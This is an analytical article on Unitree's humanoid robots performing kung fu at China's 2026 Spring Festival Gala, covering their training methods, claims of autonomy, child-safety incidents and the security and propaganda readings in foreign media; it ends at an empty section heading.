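# Foreign reactions and security concerns after Unitree's kung fu performance at the 2026 Spring Festival Gala

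## The kung fu performance of 16 February 2026

On 16 February 2026, humanoid robots made by the Chinese company Unitree performed a kung fu routine with children on the Spring Festival Gala, the variety show that China's state broadcaster airs every Lunar New Year's Eve. The routine was called *WuBOT*, from *wu*, the Chinese word for martial. Over the following month, newspapers and analysts outside China, and a witness before the US Congress, cited it as evidence of Chinese strength or as a warning.

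Robots and pupils of the Tagou martial arts school, in Henan province, fought mock duels with staffs, swords and nunchucks. The robots also vaulted over tables, turned backflips and ran from one formation to the next. A Reuters report in BusinessWorld (2026) noted how close the weapons came to the children. The Asia Business Daily's *From Drunken Boxing to Vaulting* (2026) describes a passage of "drunken boxing", a style that imitates a drunkard's stagger, in which one robot lay sprawled on the floor and then sprang up as the children approached. The director, Chi Yuhan, had scripted this apparent accident after footage of a robot falling in rehearsal gave the team the idea. Chi told the broadcaster that robots might one day train beside children in a "future martial arts academy", and an eleven-year-old pupil compared the sparring to practice with senior disciples. Geopolitechs' *Kung Fu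 Robot at the 2026 Spring Festival Gala* (2026) gives both remarks in English.

The performance used two Unitree models, the small and fairly cheap G1 and the larger H2. Counts of the G1s differ. The Hangzhou government's *Cyber kung fu show at Chinese New Year Gala* (2026) gives "dozens", while Reuters reported over a dozen humanoids. The best number is 24, which Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, gave to the Chinese outlet 36Kr late that night. Cheng's *After this year's gala spectacle, where is Unitree Robotics headed?* has the interview in English. According to Unitree's *Kung Fu Meets Spring* (2026), an H2 closed the Beijing routine as a "Sword Grandmaster" and joined a young performer in a fist-and-palm salute. In Yiwu, an eastern city that hosted one of the gala's secondary stages, an H2 wore the armour of the Monkey King, the hero of the novel *Journey to the West*, and rode on robot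 dogs that stood in for his magic cloud, but it did not spar with the children.

Unitree called the routine the world's first "fully autonomous" martial arts performance by a group of humanoids, meaning that no person steered the robots during the show. People had planned and rehearsed the moves, and preparation began in November. Sceptics of robot demonstrations usually suspect teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely, moment by moment. They have some reason to, as Geopolitechs describes how Optimus, the humanoid that Tesla is developing, once suddenly made the motion of pulling off a headset, and viewers guessed that a remote operator had just removed one. Wang says of *WuBOT* that each robot sensed its surroundings and returned to its place in the formation when it drifted. Geopolitechs says remote control is possible in stage shows generally, but offers no sign of it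 in this one.

### The gala as a display of technology

The gala has run every year since 1983 and lasts about four hours. China Media Group (CMG), the state conglomerate that oversees national television and radio, produces it and combines songs, opera and comedy with official messages. The space programme has featured since 2009, when the crew of China's first spacewalk mission came on stage. The whole astronaut corps followed in 2017, and engineers from the state aerospace companies in 2021. Military dance troupes also perform regularly, sometimes in front of images of new warships, fighter jets and ballistic missiles. The Space Review's *Gala time! The Chinese New Year narratives of the space program* sets out this history, and it suggests that the foreign viewers who took the robots for a message from the state had good reason to.

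Zhang (2026), in *The Conversation*, called the robot acts a "prime-time industrial signal" and linked them to Beijing's "AI plus" push and the upcoming Two Sessions, China's annual parliamentary meetings. *Spring festival gala highlights China's tech ambitions via robotics showcase* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, presents the show as proof that the country's technological focus has moved to robotics. It also credits the show with turning the jargon term "embodied AI", meaning AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot, into something the nation could see.

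Georg Stieler, who runs the robotics practice of a technology consultancy, told Reuters that the gala stands out for the "directness of the pipeline from industrial policy to prime-time spectacle". He said companies that appear on it gain government orders, investors and access to markets. Unitree's experience fits his account, since President Xi Jinping met Wang at a symposium within weeks of the 2025 gala.

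The gala also serves as advertising. Asia Society's *China 5* (2026) describes it as a "super roadshow" for robot firms preparing to go public. It is unclear how much the firms pay to appear. An AI-generated digest accompanying Caixin's *At China’s Spring Festival Gala, Robotics Becomes Big Business* (2026) puts the price at more than 100 million yuan ($14.5 million) per company, but it also places the show in 2024, so the figure deserves little trust. The digest also reports that two rival makers, UBTech and AgiBot, stayed away because of the cost. That is plausible, and it is a reason not to treat the gala's lineup as a ranking of Chinese robotics firms.

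Three other companies appeared. MagicLab's robots danced with pop singers, and one performed a continuous spin on the floor that the company calls the "Thomas 360". Noetix supplied the robots for a comedy sketch, including a lifelike double of the actress Cai Ming, and had them do backflips in a stage area of 12 square metres, according to TechNode's *Humanoid robots take center stage at 2026 Spring Festival Gala* (2026). Galbot's robot showed the least spectacular but arguably most useful skills. It cracked walnuts, picked up shards of glass, folded clothes and skewered sausages, though in a short film, which allows retakes, rather than live on stage.

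### Unitree and the folk dance of 2025

Wang founded Unitree in Hangzhou in 2016, and the company made four-legged robots for its first years. The Chinese business article *盘点宇树背后的“赢家” 早期投资人回报数百倍* (2026) recounts that an investor who visited six years before the company's share listing found a team of a dozen or so people with crude machine tools. Several well-known funds had turned the company down. Unitree first appeared on the gala around 2021 and introduced a humanoid in 2023. By its own count, it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025. Its shares began trading in Shanghai in August 2026.

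Most foreign reactions to *WuBOT* rest on a comparison with Unitree's previous gala act. In January 2025, sixteen of its H1 robots in floral vests twirled red handkerchiefs and performed *yangge*, a folk dance, with sixteen human dancers. The film director Zhang Yimou worked on the act, titled *Yang BOT* (TechNode, 2025). Xinhua now calls that dance "somewhat stiff". *China’s humanoid robots leap from stumbles to kung fu flips* (Ngo, 2026), which draws on a CNBC report, calls it "wobbly". Social media users compared the two performances on a split screen.

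The 2026 performance used 24 G1s instead of the 16 H1s of 2025. The robots ran between formations at up to four metres per second, according to Unitree, whereas in 2025 they had walked slowly, which Wang thought looked poor on stage. They carried weapons instead of handkerchiefs, and new mechanical hands let them grip and swap the weapons during the routine. Unlike the 2025 routine, this one also required robots that could fall over and get up again.

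The split-screen comparison is useful because it shows the same company on the same stage, at the same kind of event, only a year apart. However, the difference only partly reflects a year of general progress. Part of it is a change of machine, since the H1 is a full-size humanoid and the G1 is much smaller. The handkerchief dance also required slow, even movement in time with human partners, while the kung fu number required speed and height. Part of the difference also comes from work towards this particular show. Wang said that Unitree developed the fast running specifically for this gala, because dancing again "wouldn't be much of a challenge".

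### How many people watched

Published audience figures for the 2026 gala range from about 400 million to 23 billion. They all originate with CMG, and they conflict less than they seem to because they count different things.

The lowest figure is the number of people watching or listening at the same moment, which averaged 325 million and peaked above 400 million, according to CGTN (2026), CMG's international channel. The figure of 677 million counts everyone the live broadcast had reached by midnight, however briefly they watched or listened. Chen (2026), in *2026 Spring Festival Gala amass record 13.5b new media views*, calls them "viewers". The Diplomatic Society's *A Stunning Showcase at the 2026 Spring Festival Gala* (2026) more carefully describes the figure as a preliminary count of "users" across all channels, so one person with a television and a phone could be counted twice.

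CGTN's exact figure, 23.063 billion by the next morning, counts views across all media, not people, so a person who opens ten clips can add ten. It is about sixteen times the population of China. CGTN (2023) blurred this distinction when it reported that the gala of that year had reached 16.216 billion "people", roughly twice the world's population. The advertised rise of 37.3 percent over 2025 is also doubtful. It matches a 2025 total of 16.8 billion, but CGTN's *CMG's 2025 Spring Festival Gala breaks records with 16.8 bln global views* (2025) labels that total global, while the channel describes the 2026 total as domestic.

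CGTN reported that the gala took 79.29 percent of the live television audience, the highest share in 13 years. Ngo reported this as the highest live audience in 13 years, which is a different claim, since a programme can take a larger share of a shrinking audience. The record was narrow, as Reuters put the 2025 share at 79 percent.

Independent audience figures for the gala are few and old. Guinness World Records credited the show with 498.7 million unique viewers in 2012, according to the Macau Daily Times. The Space Review says Guinness recognised over a billion simultaneous viewers in 2018, which is hard to reconcile with a peak of 400 million in what CMG calls a record year. Doubts about the broadcaster's annual announcements go back to at least 2019, when The China Project's *CCTV claims this year’s Spring Festival Gala was a huge success* contrasted that year's "record-breaking" report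 with the mockery on Chinese social media. Several hundred million people is a safe estimate for the show as a whole. None of these figures measures the audience for *WuBOT* alone, although CGTN reports that AI and humanoid robots drew 21 percent of all attention to the gala, 5.4 times as much as the year before.

### Three separate worries

Some people abroad who found the performance unsettling feared that their country would lose an industry to China. Others feared that Chinese robots would spy on their owners or let hackers in, and others that the robots were future soldiers. People often raise all three fears together. The Week's *China and the rise of the humanoid robots*, for instance, moves from investors' bets on Tesla against its Chinese rivals to whether Europe should be concerned, and then to human-shaped and animal-shaped robots in armies and security services. The performance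 is much more relevant to some of these fears than to others.

Zhang (2026) argues in *The Diplomat* that China wants to shift the AI race from the performance of models in the cloud to "embodied intelligence" in the physical economy, and notes that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, visited Unitree days after the gala. Two dozen robots holding formation at a run are evidence of good engineering, but only weak evidence that a factory would want to buy them. Wang acknowledged that night that Unitree has promoted humanoids for car factories since 2024 without mass deployment, and that robots anywhere in the world still cannot outperform people in many factory tasks.

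The routine has no bearing on concerns about spying and hacking. A robot in a laboratory, shop or home has sensors and often a network connection, so its owner may fear that the maker collects the sensor data or that a stranger takes control of the limbs. These risks do not depend on how acrobatic the robot is. Assessing them requires someone to examine the software and monitor what the robot transmits.

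The fear of robot soldiers stems from dual-use technology, which serves both civilian and military purposes. Balance, speed and the ability to get up after a fall are all dual-use. Unitree has since moved a little closer to military uses. *Unitree unveils H2-X 'Kung Fu Legend Guardian'* (Global Times, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the company presented a new model, the H2-X, in a video that shows the robot shielding a person from an attack and lifting the front of a car. But the gala fight was rehearsed and used prop swords, so it does not show how the robots would perform against an enemy whose moves were not planned in advance. Establishing whether China's armed forces want such machines, and what they have done to get them, requires military records.

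The distinction matters because a remedy for one worry can fail to address the others. An import ban would keep a Chinese robot's cameras out of an American laboratory but would not stop China's army from buying the same robot. Better security would not protect Tesla's market, because a Unitree humanoid that no one could hack would still compete with Optimus and would probably sell better than a vulnerable one.

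## What the footage shows about the robots' abilities

Xinhua reported that the gala was broadcast live, so Unitree had one attempt at the routine and could not edit out a fall. That makes the recording better evidence than most robot videos, which companies release after choosing the best take. It does not show how the robots performed the routine or how often they failed in rehearsal. Almost everything known about the method comes from Unitree, but other researchers have published work on similar methods, much of it with the same G1 model, and their results allow a rough check on Unitree's account.

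### From stunt data to the stage

Unitree's engineers first pretrained a model on data from many kinds of stunts, according to Live Science's *Humanoid robots show off creepily impressive kung-fu moves* (2026), which draws on a technical blog post by the company. This gave the model a general competence at acrobatic movement. The engineers then fine-tuned it by continuing its training on the moves in the choreography. A second pretrained model handled the fast runs between formations.

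Much of this training took place in simulation, where a fall does no damage. Wang told CGTN (2026) that his team ran "hundreds of millions" of simulated tests for the highest flips before adjusting the robots in the real world. *从春晚机器人展望未来智能生活* (Chen, Yang and Ma, 2026) cites a Unitree engineer who said the company also modelled the physics of the weapons, so that in training the software learned to sense how a weapon was moving in the robot's hand and adjust the force in the joints. Nunchucks are difficult to handle because half of the weapon swings freely.

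Each robot also has to track its position on the stage, since small errors add up. A robot that lands ten centimetres off its mark after each of five flips could end up half a metre away, in a neighbour's path. Unitree says it dealt with this by combining proprioception (readings from the robot's own joints and motion sensors) with data from lidar, which measures distances by bouncing laser light off surfaces. The G1's lidar has 128 lines, according to 勃潺 (2026), in *宇树科技:Unitree G1涉及灵巧手、128线3D激光雷达等技术*. The software processes this data hundreds of times a second, and Unitree says it keeps track of the robot's position even during flips, when older methods tend to lose it.

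Finally, a control platform keeps dozens of robots in time with one another. Unitree claims "millisecond-level" synchronisation, but the footage cannot confirm this because each frame lasts 20 milliseconds even at 50 frames a second. Lian Yingying of Unitree gave CGTN a figure of 0.1 seconds for matching the robots to the music and the human performers, a margin closer to what a viewer could check.

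### How motion tracking works

Robots learn routines like this through motion tracking, which trains them to reproduce a recorded or designed movement while keeping their balance. Engineers used to write a separate set of goals for each skill, such as walking, jumping or getting up. *EGM* (2025), a paper on fast humanoid movement, explains that imitating human movement removes most of that work.

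The process starts with a reference motion, often a recording of a person. Engineers adapt it to the robot's proportions, since the G1 is only about 130 centimetres tall. A simulated robot then attempts the movement repeatedly, and after each small step the software computes a reward based on how closely the robot matched the reference. Reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, gradually shifts the robot's behaviour towards actions that receive higher rewards.

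Here is a simplified example for the angle of one joint. It is an illustration and not Unitree's own formula:

reward = exp(−error² / σ²)

The number σ sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. If σ is 0.25 radians (about 14 degrees), the reward is 1 for a perfect match, 0.85 for an error of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), and only 0.02 for an error of 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees). The robot therefore loses little reward when a knee is bent at slightly the wrong angle, but almost all of it when a leg is in the wrong place.

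*BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula of this form. It averages the squared errors over selected parts of the body to calculate separate rewards for position, orientation, speed of movement and speed of rotation, then adds the four together. It subtracts penalties for jerky actions, joints near their limits and limbs that hit each other. *HuMI* (Nai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this type of reward as standard practice, so it is reasonable to guess that Unitree uses something similar.

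A robot trained only under perfect conditions would probably fall over on a real stage. Liao and colleagues therefore vary the floor's friction and the robot's centre of mass during training, and disturb the simulated robot as it moves. They also train it most often on the hardest seconds of a routine. Copying a human pose exactly can tip the robot over, so the controller described in *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) reduces the reward for imitation when the reference pose is unstable, which leaves the robot freer to keep its balance.

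The published system closest to the one used at the gala is probably *OmniXtreme* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which was tested on a real G1 and has Unitree's founder as a co-author. A single controller tends to get worse at each move as engineers add more moves. To address this, the researchers trained a separate specialist for each motion, then trained one model to copy all the specialists. They then added a small correcting model, trained with realistic limits on the motors. For example, a motor has less turning force available at high speed, and a hard landing can cause a surge that trips its electrical protection. Without the correcting model, the real robot consistently failed at acrobatics.

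The team counted a trial as a success if the robot finished the move without a person intervening or a safety system stopping it.

| Type of move | Different motions | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips | 7 | 55 | 96% |
| Handsprings | 5 | 35 | 89% |
| Acrobatics | 4 | 15 | 80% |
| Breakdance | 5 | 22 | 86% |
| Martial arts | 3 | 30 | 93% |
| All | 24 | 157 | 91% |

These numbers make the gala look more impressive. If each of 24 robots had a 93 percent chance of completing a martial arts move, and failures were independent, all 24 would complete that move only about 18 percent of the time. They would have almost no chance of getting through ten such moves. Unless Unitree was extraordinarily lucky, its robots must have had a much higher success rate. This is plausible, because the company had three months to tune them for one fixed routine, whereas the researchers tested a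 single general controller on 24 different motions.

### What "fully autonomous" means for a rehearsed routine

Unitree's phrase "fully autonomous" rules out a person steering the robots during the show, but doesn't specify how much the robots decided for themselves. They almost certainly did more than replay a fixed series of joint positions, since one slip on landing would have spoiled every later move. Nothing in Unitree's account suggests that they watched their opponents, chose strikes or decided when to stop. People set the moves and their order in advance, and the software made the constant small corrections that kept each robot upright and in its place.

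Live Science reports Unitree's claim that the platform automated everything from planning the choreography to coordinating the robots. But people set the goals, and the director scripted at least one scene.

Teleoperation of the whole performance is unlikely. The controller that Wang and colleagues tested corrects the robot's movements 50 times a second, and no human could make corrections that fast to keep a robot balanced through a backflip. An operator could more easily have triggered each move and left the balancing to the software. Viewers cannot rule this out from the footage, so they have to rely on Unitree's word.

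Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at a Chinese institute for the electronics and information industry, described a more demanding kind of autonomy to Chen, Yang and Ma. A robot in an unfamiliar home or shopping centre would have to break a spoken instruction into tasks on the spot, without a prearranged sequence of moves.

### What the routine tested

The footage is good evidence of balance and speed, since the robots landed flips, ran in formation and stayed on their feet while holding weapons. It is also good evidence of coordination and repeatability, because when a group does the same move at once, a single take shows many trials. Geopolitechs likewise concluded that the show mainly displayed advances in hardware and balance control.

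Unitree advertised flips more than three metres high, but CGTN reports that custom-built launchers threw the robots into the air, so the flips do not show how high a G1 can jump. Controlling the rotation and landing from that height is still difficult, and Wang called the trick a global first. In August 2026, Unitree released a video of a new humanoid with more powerful legs. According to Yicai's *Unitree's 'Superman' Robot Smashes Human Record for Standing Vertical Jump* (2026), it jumps two metres from a standing start and runs at up to 12.66 metres per second, both of which beat the human records.

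The routine offers much weaker evidence about handling objects. The robots gripped and swapped weapons, but Unitree had modelled those weapons in advance. Results from Nai and colleagues suggest how much harder the general problem is. They trained a G1 to draw a sword from a scabbard on a rack, and it succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts in the setting where they had collected the training data. In tests with unfamiliar surroundings and objects, their system succeeded 70 percent of the time. They also note that the best motion-tracking controllers often miss their targets by four to six centimetres. An audience would not notice an error of that size in a kick, but it is enough to make a robot miss the hilt of a sword.

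The routine also doesn't show that the robots could fight, since the pupils of the Tagou school had rehearsed their duels and knew which blow came next. The footage would look much the same whether the robots were reacting to the children or the children had learned the robots' timing. CGTN says that the robots kept hold of their weapons while people pulled on them, both in the scenes with staffs and in those where a performer seizes a weapon. This is a useful ability, but a pull that comes at a planned moment is much easier to resist than one from an opponent who is trying to win.

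Chinese experts had similar reservations. Liu Shaoshan, who heads embodied AI at a research institute in Shenzhen, told Chen, Yang and Ma that a controlled environment and repeated tuning can raise a performance's success rate. Robots at work also have to be affordable, efficient and safe, and he expects progress in hands to matter more than another display of whole-body movement. The American bank Goldman Sachs saw major progress in hardware and body control but thought the robots' AI was still unproven. *Has China already secured its ticket to the era of widespread robotics?* (Liu, 2026) is more enthusiastic about the industry but also points out that the stage was a controlled environment and that engineers have yet to make such robots work reliably in open ones.

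### Did one of the robots fall?

News reports disagree about whether anything went wrong. *(VIDEO) China's Humanoid Robots Steal Spotlight with Dazzling Kung Fu Performance* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that "not a single robot faltered". But *جنود آليون* (Noon Post, 2026), an Arabic-language article about Chinese military robots, reported that one robot fell during a clash and got up without help.

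The two reports probably describe the same event. The director had scripted an apparent accident for the drunken boxing scene, and someone who did not know the script could easily take it for a real one. Noon Post gives no time or detail that would point to a second fall, and none of the other accounts of the evening mentions one. The fall was therefore most likely choreographed, although Unitree has not confirmed this.

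Getting up was a feat whether the fall was planned or accidental, but a planned fall is easier to recover from because the engineers know in advance roughly how the robot will be lying. A viewer who took the scripted fall for an accident would therefore have overestimated what the gala showed about the robots' ability to recover from unplanned falls. Researchers are working on this ability. *KungfuAthleteBot* (2026), for instance, combines training in fast martial arts movements with training in getting up after falls.

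### Safety near children

Wang told CGTN that martial arts make robots more stable, and that robots which manage such complex movements should be safe to work beside people. Good balance does make a robot less likely to fall onto a child, but a stable robot can still kick a child who gets in its way if it doesn't stop in time.

A few months after the gala, a humanoid robot kicked a boy of kindergarten age during a martial arts show at an amusement park in Xinjiang, in north-western China. According to Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, a report for The Asia Business Daily based on the South Korean news agency Yonhap, the boy leaned in close while the robot was doing a spinning kick, and its foot hit him in the abdomen. He doubled over in pain but reportedly escaped serious injury. Chinese media identified the robot as a G1. The video spread widely, and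 NBC News shared it on Facebook on 8 June, according to Johnson (2026), in *You have to see this! Child kicked by robot at amusement park*.

It is unclear who or what controlled the robot. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said it was functioning "as intended". The boy's parents said that staff were steering it and did nothing to help afterwards, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), but this report deserves some caution because it comes from RT en Español, a Russian state outlet. The parents' account implies that an operator made a mistake. The engineers' account is more worrying because it implies that the robot carried out its programme with a child in range, which could happen at any show where the audience can walk up to the robot.

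Published research suggests why a robot might not stop. The motion-tracking controller that Liao and colleagues describe receives the reference motion and data about the robot's own position, joints and speed. It has no camera input, so it cannot detect a child before the foot makes contact. Its training may even make the contact worse, because engineers reward it for continuing the movement despite disturbances, which would include a collision with a child. Unitree's gala robots had lidar, but the company describes using it to locate the robots and does not mention detecting people. Some researchers are trying to make robots gentler. *CompliantBot* (2026), for example, adds a reward for yielding to contact by a set amount to the usual reward for tracking the motion, which would soften a blow but not prevent it.

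Lim puts the force of a G1's kick at about 100 newtons and compares it to the impact of a ten-kilogram object. This figure is not very informative, because 100 newtons is the weight of ten kilograms at rest, and the force of a real impact depends on how quickly the foot stops. Lim also reports that in an earlier incident, in March, a G1 swung its arm during a dance at a festival in Shanxi province and injured a child.

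The larger H2 could do more harm. VnExpress' *China’s Unitree six-foot humanoid robot shows off precise flying kicks* lists it at about 180 centimetres tall and 70 kilograms, and describes Wang stepping back, visibly startled, when one came at him with a flying kick. At the gala, an H2 took a young performer's hands for the closing salute. The children there were safe mainly because everyone had rehearsed where to stand. The boy in Xinjiang had not rehearsed, and most people who meet a robot in a shop or on a street will not have done so either.

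### The H2-X video and the failed flip

In October 2026 Unitree unintentionally tested how well a polished video predicts live behaviour. On 21 October it released a video of the H2-X, its new model for security and rescue work. In the video, the robot lifts the front of a car, kicks in a car door and does a flip after jumping from a platform about four metres high. Global Times reported that the H2-X can operate for up to eight hours, compared with three for the standard H2.

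The next day, an H2-X attempted a side flip during a live kung fu demonstration at a conference in Hangzhou. It failed and lost part of a leg, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026), which relied on footage circulating online. Unitree did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

Even the G1 that Wang and colleagues tested failed about one flip in 27, so an occasional fall is normal for this kind of machine and does not show that the video was misleading. The fall does illustrate how little viewers can learn about the failure rate from a video, since a company can film a flip until it works and publish only that attempt. VnExpress' *50 China's humanoid robots perform synchronized kung fu* (2026) describes a later group video that Unitree labelled "live-action, not AI-generated". The label addresses the suspicion of computer-generated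 images but does not show how many takes the company needed.

Landymore (2026), in *Unitree Unveils Fearsome Bodyguard Robot*, points out that nobody outside the company knows whether the robot in the H2-X video was acting on its own, following programmed moves or being controlled by a remote operator. He also describes a rescue in which the robot dives to save a child, played by a dummy, from a slowly moving car. The impact sends the dummy flying onto the pavement, and a real child could have suffered a brain injury.

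The gala was live, so it is a better guide than the H2-X video to how the robots behave live. But it is a guide only to similar performances, with months of preparation, a known stage and partners who know their places. A robot bodyguard would have none of these advantages, since an attacker chooses the time and place. Wang seems to accept that robots are not yet ready for such work. At the conference where the H2-X fell, he said the breakthrough in understanding and carrying out real-world tasks could come as early as 2027.

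## How foreign media and viewers described the performance

Live Science's headline called the robots' moves "creepily impressive", reflecting both the admiration and the unease in the foreign reaction. The article doesn't explain what was creepy. It describes Unitree's stronger joint motors, new hands and positioning software, mostly from the company's own account, and makes no argument about spying, warfare or the safety of the children. If anything, it relies too heavily on the company, since its opening line presents Unitree's "fully autonomous" claim as fact.

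The headline described the robots as unsettling, but the article discussed lidar. Other outlets also ran alarming headlines above calmer reports, so a count of headlines would make the coverage look more fearful than it was.

### Amazement at a year's progress

In the first days, the most common reaction was amazement at how far the robots had come since the handkerchief dance of 2025. In Reuters' *China's humanoid robots take centre stage for Lunar New Year showtime* (2026), the robotics consultant Georg Stieler called the jump in performance "striking". He also took the robots' control of their movements as a sign that Unitree was developing robot "brains", meaning software for fine motor tasks in real factories. His inference is harder to defend than his praise, because a robot that can land a backflip may still be bad at fitting parts on an assembly line.

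Euronews' *China's advanced humanoid robots perform during Spring Festival gala* (2026) counted the robots among the most spectacular performers. The Indian broadcaster NDTV quoted an X user, Ramesh Srivats, who felt "amazement, admiration, and I must admit, envy". Srivats did not mention industry, but envy is close to the fear of losing an industry to China.

Some admirers extrapolated from the progress made in one year. Evrim Kanbur, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, called it "magical" on X and asked readers to imagine what 36 months would bring. Martin's article for the Australian outlet The Nightly, *Chinese New Year Robot Kungfu Gala*, drew heavily on her post. But two performances are a poor basis for a trend, particularly when they used different machines. Progress also looks much less sudden when measured from 2016, when the Shenzhen company UBTech put 540 small humanoids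 on the gala stage, according to CGTN's *Chinese humanoid robots gallop towards consumer market*. Kanbur thought humanoids had first appeared there in 2025.

The comparison of the two years spread partly by copying. The American website Daily Dot quotes one X user as writing that the robots had "evolved from robots to 'humans'" in a year, and also embeds a post by a different user, Li Zexin, that contains the same sentence, so the two posts are hardly independent reactions. Another post in the article put the Chinese audience at a billion, well above even the broadcaster's figure of 677 million. Daily Dot's writer also mistakenly described the 2025 robots as sparring, when they had performed a folk dance.

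### What unsettled people

The unease had several different objects, and the robots' skill at fighting was only one of them.

BGR, a consumer technology site, ran the most frightening headline of the group, *China's Robot Demonstration Feels Like Something From A Sci-Fi Nightmare*, but its worry was one of the more sensible ones and did not involve armies. It pointed out that a single mistake could have injured a child, and wondered how robots acting out programmed motions would have responded to an accident. Events bore out this fear of injury more directly than any other fear in the early coverage when a humanoid kicked a small boy at an amusement park in Xinjiang a few months later.

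Below the headline of *Chinese Robots Can Now Run Up Walls*, the technology site Futurism asked whether this was the best time to arm robots with spears and swords. Tangermann wrote in the article that nunchucks would not give China an edge on the battlefield, in the workforce or in the home. His main doubt was whether the skills would transfer to anything useful. He also noted that Chinese regulators had warned of a bubble because so many robotics companies were entering the market.

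Posts on X were blunter. Martin quoted one unnamed user who wrote, "Our end is near and people call this beautiful," and found many references to the film The Terminator. Daily Dot reproduced a post in which @DrEricDing warned that the "arrival of the Terminator is closer than you think". None of the posts in either article gives a reason to think that a robot performing a rehearsed routine is a step towards a machine that chooses to kill people.

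One user quoted by the Daily Dot asked why a country with as many people as China needs robots, and whether there would be any work left once machines had human skills.

A more common complaint was that the robots were no use around the house. A Reddit user in Tangermann's article wanted one that does the laundry. Daily Dot quoted someone who wanted a robot to load the dishwasher and clean the bathtub, and Martin quoted a user who said the robots had mastered kung fu but still couldn't fold laundry properly. All three articles include housework jokes, while two mention the Terminator. That is a tiny sample, but it suggests that many viewers saw the routine as a stunt and were not especially frightened.

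Notebookcheck's *Lunar New Year 2026* (2026) reported that many Reddit users praised the technical execution, while others thought the routine was pre-programmed or based on motion capture. The skeptics were largely right about the method. This doesn't contradict Unitree's phrase "fully autonomous", which only ruled out someone steering the robots during the show.

### A display by the state

Reporters and analysts wrote less about fear than about politics. Reuters opened its report with Beijing's industrial policy and push to dominate humanoid robots, and compared the gala's place in Chinese life to the Super Bowl's in the United States. It noted that Xi Jinping had met five founders of robotics start-ups within a year, about as many as he had met from the electric vehicle or semiconductor industries. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst in Beijing, told Reuters that "in an early market, attention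 becomes a resource", and that humanoids are the kind of robot the public and officials find easiest to understand.

*Spring Festival* (2026), from the German news service Table.Media, described the gala as a soft-power stage and the robot acts as a show of force, by which it meant technological strength and pride in Chinese manufacturing. The Next Web's *When robots outshine humans, I have to ask* called the evening "industrial policy with flair". It also mentioned complaints from Chinese viewers, which rarely reached foreign readers, that the gala had turned into a consumer electronics fair.

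Stuff, a South African technology site, said the show "probably is" propaganda but still found the display very impressive. This seems right, because robots can land their flips even if a government has a political reason for putting them on television. Stuff gave much of the credit to the programmers, and to the human performers for staying calm while the robots jumped around them.

The most hostile account came from the Epoch Times, a newspaper group founded by followers of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. Zhuang (2026), in *China's AI Robot Spectacle Masks Harsh Commercial Realities, Experts Say*, argued that audiences had seen a carefully scripted demonstration. His best evidence came from Chinese press reports that one company, which he does not name, built a full-size replica of the gala stage in an empty factory and marked the floor in one-metre squares so that a backflip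 would end in the right square. Its engineers revised the robots' motion more than 300 times. These details fit what Unitree and other researchers have disclosed about such training, and help explain how the robots could be reliable on the night.

Zhuang's conclusion that viewers saw the robots' "best take" goes too far, since nobody could choose between takes in a live show. His other main charge, that people operated some of the robots by remote control, is also weak. It comes from Frank Tian Xie, a professor of business at the University of South Carolina Aiken. Zhuang mentions footage circulating online in which an operator with a controller followed each robot, but he does so right after discussing mishaps at earlier races and does not say that the footage shows the gala. An operator may also carry a controller only to stop a robot that malfunctions.

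These articles quote few roboticists. Reuters interviewed a consultant and a market analyst. The Next Web cited unnamed "robotics experts" for its caution that humanoids still do best with pre-programmed movements and adapt poorly to unpredictable surroundings. Zhuang quoted Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, as saying that robots have less common sense than a cat, but LeCun said this at Davos in January, before the performance.

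### A message to foreign armies?

On 18 February, Noon Post, an Arabic-language site, published the most openly military interpretation of the performance. It called the routine a coded telegram to the world's capitals announcing that the age of embodied AI had arrived, and used it to introduce a survey of Chinese military robots. The survey's evidence concerns other machines, namely robot dogs with rifles, armed four-legged "wolves" at a parade, and a robot that copies a soldier's movements. The article also quotes Chinese military writing about humanoids. Some of this is serious evidence about the army's interests, but none of it shows that the gala's planners meant to send a military message.

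The only item in the article that shows Unitree humanoids as soldiers is an AI-generated video. The X user who posted it labelled it as AI-generated and supported the idea, arguing that robot troops would reduce casualties.

The rest of the programme is a better test of Noon Post's reading. Linda Zhang (2026) reviewed it in *Spring Festival Gala Centers High-Tech Again* for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute that is generally wary of Beijing. She found the usual song by soldiers, this time from a unit stationed in Qinghai, and a short clip of the 2025 military parade. Otherwise the armed forces stayed in the background, and she saw no indication that the Communist Party was preparing the population for war. She acknowledges that the organisers may have wanted to keep attention away from an army troubled by corruption scandals. But if they wanted viewers to connect the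 robots with military power, they did little with an unusually good opportunity.

Other robots had a gentler role in the comedy sketch, in which a grandmother complains that her grandson never visits and says she prefers her humanoid "grandsons", who look after her. Zhang interprets this as a reference to China's ageing population. Foreign viewers who saw only the kung fu clip would have missed this reference.

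The table sets the main descriptions beside the evidence that each one rests on.

| Source | Description of the performance | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| Live Science | "Creepily impressive" | Unitree's technical account |
| BGR | Like a science-fiction nightmare | Robots and children close together on stage |
| Tangermann | Dazzling, but of doubtful use | The footage, Reuters interviews, a Reddit comment |
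| Daily Dot | Stunning, with a disputed purpose | Posts on X |
| Reuters | Industrial policy on prime-time television | A consultant, an analyst, sales figures |
| Stuff | Probably propaganda, and very good | The footage and a rehearsal video from Unitree |
| Zhuang | A scripted promotion | Chinese press reports, a business professor |
| Noon Post | A geopolitical and military message | Other military robots and army writing |

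Several of these accounts also draw on Reuters, so they are less independent than they look. Tangermann took Zhao's remarks from the Reuters report, and BGR cited Reuters on Beijing's technological ambitions. Noon Post's market figures resemble those in the Reuters report, but it mixes up the sources. It cites the bank Morgan Stanley for a 90 percent Chinese share of shipments in 2026, whereas Reuters cited the research firm Omdia for that share and gave the year as 2025.

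### How Chinese state media used the praise

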